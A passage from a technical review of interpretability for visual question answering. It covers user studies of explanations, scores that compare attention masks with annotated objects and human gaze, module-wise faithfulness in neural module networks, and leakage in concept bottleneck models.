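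People can also come to feel they understand more without making better decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 students visual puzzles that involved choosing the missing panel of a pattern. The students first answered alone, then saw an AI model's answer, and then an explanation of it. The explanation was either a text or an occlusion map, which shows how much blacking out a small square of the image changes the model's score.

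| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1–5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved accuracy but not confidence, while the explanation improved confidence but not accuracy. These figures combine the texts and the maps, so they do not isolate the effect of the maps.

### Whether people can predict the answer

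In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) tested how well people could learn to predict the behavior of a visual question answering model. The model produced one attention map over the image and another over the words of the question. Each of the 280 crowd workers saw a single question, such as "What color is the umbrella?", with 100 different images, the first 50 of them for practice.

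Some of the workers had to predict the model's exact answer. This was difficult because the researchers had paired questions and images at random, so the object in the question was often missing from the image. Workers who received no feedback during practice predicted 21.27% of the answers correctly, less than the 31.43% they would have scored by always naming the model's most common answer to the question. Workers who saw the model's real answer after each practice image predicted 51.11% correctly.

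Attention maps made no significant difference, whether or not the workers also received feedback. Grad-CAM, which computes a heat map from gradients after the model has answered, made no significant difference either, nor did a chart of the model's confidence. People learned more from fifty examples of the model's behavior than from any of the explanations. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried the task themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that were not there.

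Grad-CAM did better in a study of image classifiers. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 experiments with 50 people each. In one, participants saw a photograph of a bird with four heat maps, one for each possible species, and were asked which species the model had chosen. The species names were hidden so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants were right 69.2% of the time when the model's choice was correct and 53.6% when it was wrong, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

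BagNet, another classifier in the study, adds up the values in each species' heat map and chooses the species with the highest total, which is always the one whose map has the most red. The maps therefore show exactly how the model decides, but they did not help participants much. Participants picked the right map in only 50.4% of the cases where the model was correct and 30.0% of those where it was wrong. The maps for the leading species probably looked too similar to compare the totals by eye.

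### Whether people can detect a wrong answer

Hu and colleagues also tested whether workers could tell from the maps if a network had answered correctly. They collected 100 correct and 100 wrong answers from each network and showed workers the maps without the final answer. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Network | Workers' accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Stack network, trained with correct programs | 54.5% | 47.6–61.4% |
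| Stack network, trained without them | 62.5% | 55.8–69.2% |
| MAC | 56.5% | 49.6–63.4% |

Only the middle result is clearly better than guessing. The network with the highest clarity rating has the lowest score here, although the differences between the three are within the margin of error. Hu and colleagues suspect that the network trained with correct programs learned to imitate steps that looked sensible but were not the ones it used to solve the problem.

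The maps' contribution to the 62.5% is also unclear, because people can sometimes tell from the image and question alone that a model will struggle. In the study by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, always predicting success would have been right 58.29% of the time. Workers without maps or feedback reached 62.66%, and feedback raised this by 13 points. Maps again made no significant difference.

The maps in that study may have contained information that people failed to use. A small neural network given the question and the Grad-CAM map predicted the model's failures with 73.14% accuracy, compared with 65% for a similar network given the question and general image features.

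*A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (2020) reached a more favorable conclusion. Its participants saw an image, a question and explanations, and predicted whether the system would answer correctly. Explanations improved their predictions when the system was wrong. Participants may have recognized the errors, or the explanations may have made them more suspicious in general. Distinguishing the two requires checking whether participants also rejected more correct answers when they saw explanations.

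Kim and colleagues found that participants who saw one prediction at a time with its Grad-CAM map accepted 72.4% of the correct bird predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. In the version with four maps, participants had to identify both the model's choice and the correct species. They identified the correct species 71.2% of the time when the model was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, which is about what guessing would give. When the model was wrong, they could still identify its choice 53.6% of the time, so being able to predict the model did not enable them to identify the correct species.

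One of their experiments comes close to the tracing procedure described above. ProtoTree classifies an image with a decision tree, checking at each step whether part of the image resembles a stored example. Participants had to pick the first step they disagreed with. Their accuracy was 52.8%, not significantly better than the 50% expected by chance. They did understand how decision trees work, since they scored 86.5% on questions about a simple one.

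*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes the design of these tests for models like ProtoTree, partly because participants did not see how strongly the model had matched each part and because the tests did not follow the model's own process. Participants also received only a short introduction to the method. An engineer who knows the modules and can rerun them may do better, but the experiment gives no reason to expect that an ordinary user can find the faulty step just by looking.

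The second puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues compared five groups of 20 people. The group without help solved 24.6% of the puzzles. The four groups that saw the AI's answers solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant difference between seeing the answer alone and with a heat map, a text or the model's probabilities. The AI was right on 60% of the puzzles. With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. The researchers had also rescaled every heat map, so even a nearly empty one had a bright spot.

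In current vision-language models, the general appearance of an attention map seems to be a poor guide to errors. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) found almost no correlation between measures of how attention is distributed over the image and whether the answer is correct. A classifier trained on 11 such measures reached 52–55% accuracy, close to chance. A more elaborate classifier, tested separately on a single architecture, did somewhat better. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that a map's sharpness does not indicate whether the answer is correct, and advises against showing maps to users as a reason to trust an answer. Neither result rules out that a person could notice when a map lies on the wrong object by comparing it with the question.

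The most encouraging user study is in *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (Indrehus, Duric and colleagues, 2026), which presents a model that answers questions about documents. The model first produces a heat map of the parts of the page relevant to the question. It then draws a box around the answer's predicted location and reads the answer from that box alone. The study's 17 participants correctly recognized 88% of the right answers and 91% of the wrong ones. When they saw only the heat map and the box, they could work out the correct answer 88% of the time if the model had been right and 15% of the time if it had been wrong.

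The study is small, and the model's designers ran it themselves. Many people would also notice a wrong answer by reading the document, so the rates of 88% and 91% do not measure how much the box contributed. Still, a box might help here. On average, the model's box covered 70% of the true answer's area when its answer was correct and 13% when it was wrong, so most of its errors were probably errors of location, which a box makes visible. The participants could also compare the text in the box with the model's answer. The people looking at birds had no such check, because seeing where a model looked does not tell a non-expert which species is in the picture.

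## Scoring masks against the objects they should mark

The faults described in the previous section appeared in images that the network's designers had picked. Measuring how often masks mark the right objects requires scoring many masks automatically, and the scoring program needs the locations of those objects. CLEVR images come with these locations, but for photographs people have to supply them by drawing boxes around objects or by letting researchers record where they look.

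### Precision and recall on CLEVR

Mascharka and colleagues call a mask interpretable if it highlights the correct objects without ambiguity. To measure this, they generated 1,000 images and 10,000 questions with CLEVR's software and ran TbD-net on them. For the masks from Attention modules, such as "keep the metal things", they checked how often the center of mass of a highlighted region fell on an object that the step should have marked.

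The check measures precision, the share of highlighted regions that fall on a correct object, and recall, the share of correct objects that the mask highlights. Suppose an image contains two metal objects, and the mask for metal has five regions, one on each metal object and three on the empty floor. Precision is 2/5 = 0.40 and recall is 2/2 = 1.0. If the score leaves out regions on the background, only the two correct regions remain and precision rises to 1.0.

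These are the published values, with the accuracy of each version for comparison:

| Version | Recall | Precision | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14×14, no penalty | 0.86 | 0.41 | 98.7% |
| 14×14, with penalty | 0.92 | 0.90 | 98.5% |
| 28×28, with penalty | 0.99 | 0.98 | 99.1% |

The first version rarely confused one object with another, and its precision on foreground objects alone was already 0.95. So out of every 100 highlighted regions, about 41 lay on a correct object, 2 on a wrong object and 57 on empty background.

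The penalty on attention more than doubled precision while accuracy fell slightly, so precision measures how legible a mask is as well as how well the network locates objects. Choosing between the first two versions by precision alone would mean picking the one that makes more mistakes.

Recall also improved, perhaps because faint noise next to an object can pull a region's center of mass off the object. The finer grid probably helped with neighboring objects. If two metal objects merge into one region, its center may lie in the gap between them, which counts as one wrong region and two missed objects.

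A center of mass doesn't measure a region's size, so a region that covers the sphere and half the floor around it can still count as correct. The number of regions also depends on the threshold at which a cell counts as highlighted, which the paper's main text doesn't give. If the three floor patches in the example have a value of 0.05, a threshold of 0.1 removes them and raises precision from 0.40 to 1.0 without any change to the network. Anyone who reports this score should report the threshold too.

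The published values cover only the Attention modules, which Mascharka and colleagues describe as the simplest, so they provide no evidence about the masks for "right of" or "same color".

### Photographs with marked objects

*GQA* (Hudson and Manning, 2019) introduced a similar score for photographs. Its dataset has 113,000 images and 22 million questions generated from annotations of the objects in each image. The grounding score is the share of a model's attention that falls on the region the question or answer refers to.

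Hudson and Manning's MAC network scored 82.24% for its attention, and the BottomUp model scored 78.47%. Their answer accuracy was much lower, at 54.06% for MAC and 49.74% for BottomUp, compared with 41.07% for a network that never saw the images.

Both models used features of detected objects. When the researchers used a grid of image features instead, the grounding score dropped to 43%. They concluded that object features let a model focus on more relevant regions. But an object detector also rules out some irrelevant regions before attention begins, so a model limited to detected objects has few chances to attend to bare floor. The score also depends on the size of the correct region. If that region fills 30% of the image, a map that spreads attention evenly scores 30%, so a grounding score is hard to interpret without that baseline.

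A single region per question is also too coarse for checking a chain of steps. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *AiR*, used GQA's programs to determine which objects each step should attend to. For "Is there a bag to the left of the girl that is wearing jeans?", these are the jeans, then the girl, then the bag. Their score, AiR-E, starts by standardizing the map:

`A*(x) = (A(x) − μ) / σ`

The standardized attention at a pixel `x` is `A*(x) = (A(x) − μ) / σ`, where `A(x)` is the raw attention, `μ` is the mean of the map and `σ` is its standard deviation. An object's score is the average of `A*` inside its bounding box. A score of 0 means that the object received average attention, and a score of 2 means that it received attention two standard deviations above average.

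AiR-E and the share of attention on the object can give very different verdicts. Take a map of 100 cells in which the correct object fills four:

| Mask | Value on the object | Value elsewhere | Share of attention on the object | AiR-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear find, faint background | 0.90 | 0.05 | 43% | 4.90 |
| Clear find, no background | 0.90 | 0.00 | 100% | 4.90 |
| Nearly empty | 0.05 | 0.01 | 17% | 4.90 |

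Standardizing removes an even background and any difference in overall strength, much as rescaling a mask for display does. This helps when comparing models whose maps have different ranges, but it means that AiR-E can't be used to tell whether a step found anything. Real masks have uneven background noise, which does lower the score.

AiR-E is lenient on steps that select a category. It takes the highest score among the correct objects, so a mask that marks one of three chairs can score as well as one that marks all three. Recall for that mask would be only 0.33, which is more useful if the question is how many chairs there are. For steps that relate or compare objects, AiR-E averages the scores of the groups involved, so a mask has to cover both groups to do well.

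Questions about missing objects need a special rule. In *Attention in Reasoning* (2022), the extended version of the study, Chen and colleagues give the example "Is there a red bottle on top of the table", with the answer "no". They treat objects that often appear with the missing one as the correct regions. Those regions are sensible places to search, but on CLEVR the correct mask for a missing object is empty.

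### Comparisons with human attention

To find the image regions that a question depends on, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, showed crowd workers a blurred image, a question and its answer. The workers sharpened as few regions as possible while still allowing someone else to answer the question. Other people answered 78.7% of the questions correctly from the partly sharpened images, compared with 80.0% from the originals, so the sharpened regions held nearly everything a person needed. The dataset, VQA-HAT, covers about 60,000 question-image pairs.

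To compare a model's map with a human one, the researchers reduced both to a 14×14 grid, ranked the cells by attention and computed the correlation between the two rankings. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They used ranks so that how sharply peaked a map was would not affect the result.

| Compared with human maps | All questions | Only human maps that avoid the center |
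|---|---|---|
| Stacked attention network | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| Co-attention network, question-level map | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| General map of what attracts the eye | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| Another person's map | 0.623 | – |

The general map predicts where people look when they have no task, so it does not depend on the question. It still agreed with the human maps better than either network did, largely because people tend to look at the center of an image and many questions are about things there. A map that marked only the center scored 0.458.

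Das and colleagues then removed every human map that correlated positively with the center. The general map's score fell below zero. The co-attention network now scored higher than the general map, although its score dropped by more than half. This test is harsh, since any map that favors the center must do badly on the questions that remain. A gentler approach is to report a center map's score alongside the model's.

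*Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes such a baseline, a center map that averages people's eye fixations on the 199 other images in the study. The researchers scored two current VLMs, Molmo 7B-D and Qwen3.5 9B, and four models they had trained themselves. They expressed the results as a percentage of the highest score that human agreement allows. The center map again predicted gaze well, but the researchers' four models still agreed with human gaze after the center map was accounted for.

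Sharpening a region with a mouse is not the same as looking at it. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets* (2025) notes that people sometimes unblur irrelevant regions, which adds noise to VQA-HAT. Chen and colleagues raised a similar concern and recorded eye movements instead. They had 20 people wear a headset with an eye tracker and answer 1,422 questions about 987 photographs, with three seconds to view each image. The table shows AiR-E scores for people and for two versions of the same model:

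| Step | People | Attention over detected objects | Attention over a grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select a category | 2.913 | 1.586 | 0.145 |
| Relate objects | 3.516 | 2.243 | 0.305 |
| Compare objects | 2.669 | 1.204 | −0.110 |
| Query an attribute | 3.951 | 3.241 | 0.725 |

People who answered correctly looked at the relevant objects more than people who answered wrongly. For query steps, they scored 4.169, compared with 2.032 for those who answered wrongly. The link between score and success was weaker in the models. For the grid version, the correlation was near zero for most types of step and −0.170 for relating objects.

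Chen and colleagues concluded that grid attention maps do not reflect how the models make decisions. Their result doesn't establish that, since a map can accurately reflect how a model makes a decision without marking the objects that a correct solution needs.

The eye tracker also recorded the order in which people looked at things. In the first second, they looked mostly near the center. They then turned to the objects of the early steps, and those who answered correctly moved on to the objects of the later steps. The maps from three kinds of model that produce several maps per question, including MAC, did not follow this order. They matched the objects of the third or fourth step best and mostly missed the earlier ones, which a single grounding score for the whole question would have hidden. In the CLEVR examples that Hudson and Manning picked for their 2018 paper, MAC's maps did move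 from object to object. The two studies used different images and features, but the contrast is a reason to score each step over many questions before describing a sequence of maps as a sequence of reasoning.

Some recent comparisons use "attention" in a different sense. Wang and Vallejo (2026), in *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, prompted models such as GPT-4o to predict which parts of a scene attract attention, and compared the predictions with people's gaze. A close match shows that a model can estimate where people look, but gives no evidence about which regions the model itself relies on when it answers a question. Gemini Pro ranked ahead on three of the four measures, and GPT-4o on the other.

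### What a high score supports

A high score over many images is evidence that masks mark the objects their steps name, and this evidence is strong for TbD-net's Attention modules on CLEVR. However, a high score does not show that later steps used the masks.

As the tests with altered animal pictures showed, VLMs can attend to the right place and still get the answer wrong. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Seeing but Not Believing* using VisualCoT, a dataset in which people have drawn boxes around the evidence for each answer. They scored each layer of a model by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen image patch inside the boxes gets more attention than a randomly chosen one outside them. Chance would give a score of 0.5.

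The deeper layers attended much more to the evidence than to the rest of the image, whether the answer was right or wrong. In one wrong answer, the model linked the brand name "logitech" with "nano receiver". The researchers suspect that the two had often appeared together in its training text and that the image did not override this association. In such a case, the attention would still score highly against the boxes.

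*Attention in Reasoning* describes two further ways a map can score well while the answer is wrong. The map may cover only one of two objects the question requires, or it may cover the right object but the model may fail to recognize it, as happened with a policeman in one photograph.

Chen and colleagues also replaced a trained model's attention with other maps. Random attention lowered its accuracy by 7.39%, and attention on the correct objects raised it by 8.00%. The location of attention therefore affected the answers, but the model kept most of its accuracy with random attention. Most of its errors also remained with attention on the correct objects, since it normally answers only about half of GQA's questions correctly.

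### What a low score leaves open

A low score may mean that the model looked in the wrong place, but it can have other causes. Chen and colleagues examined some correct answers that the model could have guessed from the question, because paper bowls are less common than other kinds. In another case, the map marked the wrong boys, who also weren't wearing glasses.

The other cues can also be good ones. *GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) combines attention weights with gradients to draw one heat map for a VLM's entire answer. Shen compared these maps with the human maps in VQA-HAT. For a question about the type of tennis court in a photograph, people had marked the player, while the model's map highlighted the clay surface and the lines. For a question about whether rowers were moving forward or backward, people had marked the boat, while the model's map highlighted the oars and the splash. Shen reports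 that the model answered both questions correctly, although its maps had negative agreement scores.

The surface of a court is better evidence of its type than the player is, so the low score is no reason to call that map unfaithful. The example doesn't show that the map is faithful either, because Shen selected it and the model's written answer mentioned the orange surface and the lines, so a map of the whole answer could be expected to highlight them. A stronger test would be to change the surface in the photograph and see whether the answer changed.

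When a model makes a mistake, a faithful map of its reasoning should often score badly, like the mask on the gray cube in the running question. In another of Shen's examples, the model described a men's restroom as unisex, and the map highlighted the sinks instead of the urinal.

The score also depends on the method used to extract the map. Shen applied several methods to the same VQA-HAT questions and the same model, Qwen2.5-VL with 32 billion parameters. The rank correlation with human maps was 0.250 for GLIMPSE, 0.015 for raw attention weights and −0.153 for another method that combines attention and gradients. Because only the method changed, a low score for one kind of map is weak evidence that the model uses different parts of the image than people do.

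Shen also tested how faithful the maps were by removing the highest-ranked patches from the image and measuring the model's confidence in its answer. Lower scores mean the model lost confidence faster. With up to 30% of the patches removed, GLIMPSE scored 0.617 and the human maps scored 0.589, although the people who made them knew nothing about the model. On average, the regions people marked mattered to this model at least as much as the regions GLIMPSE picked out.

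## When a module does a different job from the one its name states

A mask can also score badly because its module has learned a different job from the one in its name. In 2017, Johnson and colleagues had concluded that modules perform their intended functions. When they exchanged single modules in a program, such as "left" for "right" or "purple" for "blue", the answer and the gradient map changed sharply.

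But the exchange only shows that the answer depends on which module runs. Suppose the module for purple things had learned to mark only purple cubes. Exchanging it for the module for blue things would still change many answers. To find out what a module does, one has to compare its output with the output its name describes. Subramanian and colleagues made this comparison in 2020 and called what it measures module-wise faithfulness.

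### A correct count from a meaningless mask

The experiments used NLVR2, a dataset that pairs two photographs with a sentence. The model judges whether the sentence is true of the photographs. An object detector proposes 36 boxes in each photograph, and each module gives every box a probability of belonging to its output. These probabilities replace the grid of numbers used in other masks. The features of the words and boxes come from LXMERT, a transformer that processes a sentence and an image together.

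For "All the dogs are black", the program is:

`equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`

The researchers gave the network the correct program for every sentence, including the words that belong to each module, so errors in translating sentences into programs could not affect the results. For 536 examples, experts drew boxes around what each step should have marked.

A box proposed by the detector counts as correct if the module gives it a probability above 0.5 and its intersection over union (IoU) with a hand-drawn box is also above 0.5. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Precision and recall have the same meaning as in the scores for TbD-net, with boxes in place of highlighted regions. The F1 score, `2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)`, is low if either precision or recall is low.

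| Version | Correct answers | F1, all steps | F1, `find` | F1, `filter` | F1, `relocate` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT without modules | 71.7% | – | – | – | – |
| Layer-count | 71.2% | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Sum-count | 68.4% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Graph-count | 69.6% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Graph-count, words without context | 67.3% | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Graph-count, pretrained on boxes | 69.6% | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
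| Graph-count with both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Best possible score | – | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.75 |

The best possible score is below 1 because the detector does not propose a suitable box for every hand-drawn one. The first three module networks differ only in how they count, and the most accurate of them has the lowest F1. In one example, that network's `find` step gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, yet its `count` step returned the correct number, three.

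The size of the gap depends on how one averages. The table shows F1 scores computed for each example and then averaged. Subramanian and colleagues also tried three alternatives:

| Method | Layer-count | Graph-count with both changes | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over examples | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| One score for all examples pooled | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| Average over single runs of a module | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
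| Average over examples, no penalty for near misses | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.89 |

The two networks rank in the same order by every method, but the better one scores four times as high as the other by the first method and only 1.4 times as high by the third. Anyone who quotes the figure of 0.11 should therefore also name the method.

A low F1 also doesn't prove that a module does a different job, because it may do the right job badly. In the researchers' error analysis, `find` scored 0.71 on average for dogs but only 0.05 for safety pins, which are rare in the dataset. Water and grass also scored low because they are hard to enclose in a box. The objects that `relocate` should mark, such as tongues and spots, fill 7% of the image on average, compared with 19% for `find`. Their small size may be why `relocate` never scored above 0.27 in the first table.

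### How a module ends up with another job

The basic networks received only "true" or "false" as feedback during training, and their modules can divide the work in many ways that lead to the same answer. For the sentence "There are two black dogs", `find` can mark all the dogs and `filter` can then select the black ones, or `find` can mark only the black dogs and `filter` can leave them unchanged. The count is two either way, so training on this sentence does not favor the first division.

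The remedy is to supervise the modules' outputs directly. Subramanian and colleagues pretrained `find` and `filter` on GQA questions such as "Are there any red cars?", using the dataset's annotations to label boxes as correct or incorrect. This raised F1 from 0.28 to 0.36 and left accuracy at 69.6%. Someone has to produce such annotations, for a related dataset if not for the task itself.

Other sentences should limit how freely the modules can divide the work differently. In "There are two dogs", `find[dogs]` has to mark every dog, whatever its color. If the module receives only the word "dogs", it cannot also mark only black dogs when a filter follows. But a transformer mixes information from the whole sentence into the representation of each word. The vector for "dogs" in "two black dogs" may therefore contain information about "black", which would let `find` behave differently in the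 two sentences.

In one photograph, `find[llamas]` failed to select any of the llamas, presumably because the representation of "llamas" also contained "eating", which appeared elsewhere in the sentence. The module was in effect looking for llamas that were eating, and there were none. When the researchers removed the words that did not belong to the module before LXMERT computed the representation, `find` selected the llamas.

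Across all steps, this change raised F1 from 0.28 to 0.33. Recall rose from 0.39 to 0.51 while precision fell from 0.37 to 0.29, so the modules found more of the right objects but also marked more wrong ones. Accuracy dropped by 2.3 points, evidently because the lost context had helped with the answers.

The general modules in the 2017 network of Hu and colleagues have a similar weakness, because the mixture of question words that guides each module can include words from other steps. *Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (Berlot-Attwell, 2021) gives the example of "red objects left of the cube", where the module for "left" may learn to find objects that are both red and to the left. Its name would then be misleading, and the later filter for red would remove nothing.

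A third cause is a later module powerful enough to do the work of the earlier ones. Layer-count multiplies each box's features by the box's probability, adds up the results and passes the sum through a small network that outputs a number. The features come from LXMERT, so they may already contain information about the rest of the image and the sentence. If the small network learns to extract the number of llamas from them, it can often output the right number even when the probabilities from `find` are inaccurate, so training does little to correct them.

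Sum-count has no access to the features and adds up the probabilities. Suppose the correct count is two and `find` gives 0.9 to three boxes, for a total of 2.7. Sum-count has no weights of its own, so training can reduce the error only by changing the probabilities. This raises F1 from 0.11 to 0.28 but creates new errors. Two overlapping boxes around the same dog count as two dogs, and twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each add up to one dog even when the image contains none.

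Graph-count is a compromise that learns to discount overlapping and improbable boxes, using fewer than 300 parameters and no image features. It has the same F1 as Sum-count and recovers 1.2 of the 2.8 points of accuracy lost by replacing Layer-count.

A program that calls ready-made tools can also get most of its performance from one of them. Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun (2023), in *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition*, studied this in ViperGPT, whose tools include BLIP-2, a vision-language model that can answer visual questions by itself. With BLIP-2 as its only tool, ViperGPT reached 95% of its original average performance on questions with free-form answers and 122% on multiple-choice questions. With every tool except BLIP-2, it reached 84% and 87%, respectively. The other tools can therefore largely replace BLIP-2, but a program's length is a poor guide to how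 many separate steps the answer needed. Since the programs are Python code, a reader can at least check which question each call passes to BLIP-2.

Finally, a module may do extra work because the program has no other module for it. Subramanian and colleagues also built a network that answers questions about written paragraphs, including football reports. To find the longest touchdown, one module should find all the touchdowns and the next should pick the one with the largest number. Without the second module, the first has to select the longest touchdown by itself, so it can no longer mark all of them.

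For this network, the score measures how far each module's output departed from the correct passages, so lower is better. The network scored 8.4 when trained without the modules for sorting and comparing, and 6.5 when trained with the full set and supervised outputs. Answer performance was also worse without those modules, at 63.8 compared with 65.7.

Adding a module can also reduce faithfulness if the module is too general. One version of the text network had a module that predicted the answer directly from the paragraph. Whenever the program consisted of this module alone, the other modules received no training. Removing it improved the faithfulness score from 9.5 to 6.9 (lower is better) but reduced answer performance from 63.5 to 60.8, because some questions required reasoning that the remaining modules could not express.

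The most thorough remedy is to let modules learn as little as possible. The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner, which Berlot-Attwell reviews, learns only to recognize properties and relations. It uses fixed rules for most of its operations, so training can't make those operations do a different job from the one their names state. But the designers have to write a rule for every new kind of operation, and the network can still misrecognize a property.

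### Teacher guidance

The modules in these networks also train on each other's errors. Early in training, `find` produces nearly random output, so `filter` gets bad input and may learn to compensate for it. Aissa, Ferecatu and Crucianu (2023), in *Multimodal Representations for Teacher-Guided Compositional Visual Reasoning*, tried to prevent this on GQA with a method called teacher forcing. At each step, the next module randomly receives either the previous module's output or the correct output. It receives the correct output less often as training continues, until the modules have to work with each other's results.

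They combined this guidance with a second kind, a penalty on each module whose output differs from the correct one. The annotated objects in GQA do not line up exactly with the detector's boxes, so the researchers matched each object either with the single best box or with every box that overlapped it enough:

| Guidance | Best box only | All overlapping boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct inputs | 54.8% | 53.6% |
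| Penalty on outputs | 59.8% | 56.3% |
| Both | 63.0% | 63.2% |

The figures are the share of questions that the network answered correctly. Correct inputs alone helped least. Training adjusts modules by working backward from the error in the answer, and the correction stops wherever the program has replaced a module's output with the correct one. The first modules therefore receive few corrections early in training. The penalty solves this by correcting each module directly.

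Aissa and colleagues present the method as a way to make each module behave as expected, and it suits that purpose well. However, they measured only answer accuracy and showed intermediate outputs for just three examples, so we don't know how much the method affects module-wise faithfulness. Their modules also use LXMERT's representations, which carry the context that misled `find[llamas]`. Replacing these with separately computed word and image features would remove that problem but lower accuracy by about 12 points.

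### New combinations of modules

Modules that do the jobs their names state might work better in unfamiliar programs. If `find[dogs]` marks dogs in every sentence, other modules should be able to use its output in new ways. Subramanian and colleagues tested this on three of their networks. In the first test, the networks trained on programs of up to seven modules and then had to run longer ones. The second test required several filters in one program after training with at most one, and the third combined two types of module that had never appeared together in training.

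The least faithful network tended to do best. The text network, however, did better when it was more faithful. It trained on questions about the largest value and was tested on questions about the smallest, and similarly for "greater than" and "less than". Supervising the modules' outputs raised its performance from 32.3 to 78.3.

The two results are less contradictory than they look. In the text experiment, supervision could teach the modules something about the operations that the final test required, whereas the image networks differed in counting method, word representations and pretraining all at once. Even the most faithful image network had an F1 of only 0.47, so its modules may have been too inaccurate to show any advantage that correct ones would have.

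Berlot-Attwell discusses another test, CLOSURE, which combines the operations of CLEVR questions in new ways. The 2017 network of Johnson and colleagues failed to generalize to it even with correct programs, which suggests that its modules depended on the arrangements they were trained in. A network that passes a single vector between modules did almost perfectly on all but one family of questions. Such a vector can't be drawn as a mask, so modules can be reusable even when people can't read their outputs. Berlot-Attwell adds that the two networks differ in several other ways, including access to image features, and that the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

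### Modules that never receive the question

TbD-net avoids one of these causes by design. Mascharka and colleagues list its modules' inputs as image features and the outputs of earlier modules, with no question text. Given the same image and mask, the module for metal things produces the same output whether the next step looks for cubes or spheres, so it can't do that step's work in advance.

The counting module is limited in the same way. It receives the image features under the mask, much as Layer-count does, but those features come from the image alone. If the question is about metal spheres, only the mask can convey that to the module. This may help explain why TbD-net's Attention masks reached a precision of 0.98 without any training on correct masks. Another possible explanation is that CLEVR images are far simpler than photographs, and no experiment has separated the two.

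A module that doesn't receive the question can still adapt to the steps that usually follow. Liu, Liu and colleagues found an example in *CLEVR-Ref+* (2019). Their dataset replaces CLEVR's questions with phrases such as "the green cylinders to the left of the brown sphere", and the model must mark the objects the phrase refers to. They adapted Johnson and colleagues' 2017 network, whose modules exchange 128 feature maps, and added a final module called Segment that turns these maps into a mask.

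After training, the researchers also attached Segment to every intermediate step and compared the resulting masks with the correct objects. The overlap was high after most modules but fell by 0.66 on average after Unique, a module that should only pass on the object it receives. Most often, though not consistently, the mask after Unique looked as if it marked everything except that object. After the next module, the masks were normal again.

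In the dataset's programs, only Relate and the modules for "same color", "same size" and so on can follow Unique. Liu and colleagues suspect that Unique had learned to prepare its input for them. Segment never came directly after Unique in training, so Unique's output didn't have to be in a form that Segment could turn into a correct mask. The object's location can't have been lost, since the next module could use it. The strange mask may therefore reflect the format of Unique's output more than a different choice of object. A TbD-net mask doesn't raise this question, because the next module receives the mask itself.

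Liu and colleagues presented their results as the first quantitative proof that modules behave as intended. These results probably differ from those on NLVR2 in large part because their network learned from the exact outlines of the correct objects, which contain far more information than NLVR2's "true" or "false" labels.

They also tested phrases that referred to nothing in the image, although every phrase in training had referred to at least one object. The network marked no pixels in just over a quarter of these cases and at most eight pixels in just over a third. In the remaining cases it marked a larger area even though the correct mask was empty, which weakens the claim that it handles such phrases correctly.

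### What the graded values can carry

Even a mask on the right objects can convey more than their location, because its values are graded. Suppose the module for large things gives 0.95 to large metal objects and 0.85 to large rubber ones. All look bright to a viewer, and the mask gets a perfect score. But the next module, which should select metal things, could use the difference in brightness instead of detecting the material, in which case the first module would have done part of the second one's job.

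Researchers have studied this problem, known as leakage, in concept bottleneck models. These models first estimate named concepts, such as whether a bird has black wings, and then use the estimates to predict the answer, such as the species. If the estimates are probabilities, they can carry information beyond whether each concept is present.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with images of handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a network to estimate the probability that a digit was a four and the probability that it was a five, using a dataset that contained neither. The correct answer to both questions was therefore always "no", which gave no information about whether a digit was odd or even. Yet a second network predicted this from the two probabilities with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

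The first network had finished training before the second one started, so its training did not reward passing on this information. The information leaked because the probability of "four" depends on how closely an image resembles a four, which differs from digit to digit. Leakage can thus occur without any training toward the final answer. In module networks, all the modules train together on the answer, so training also rewards leakage.

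Missing concepts make the problem worse, much as missing modules do. In another experiment, the answer depended on three independent properties, but the model had named concepts for only two. A network given the true yes-or-no values of those two reached an AUROC of 0.875. The concept model reached 0.999 because training had encoded information about the third property in the graded values of the other two.

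*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) gives a definition that one could apply to masks. It measures leakage as the information that graded values add about the answer when the on-off values are already known:

`leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)`

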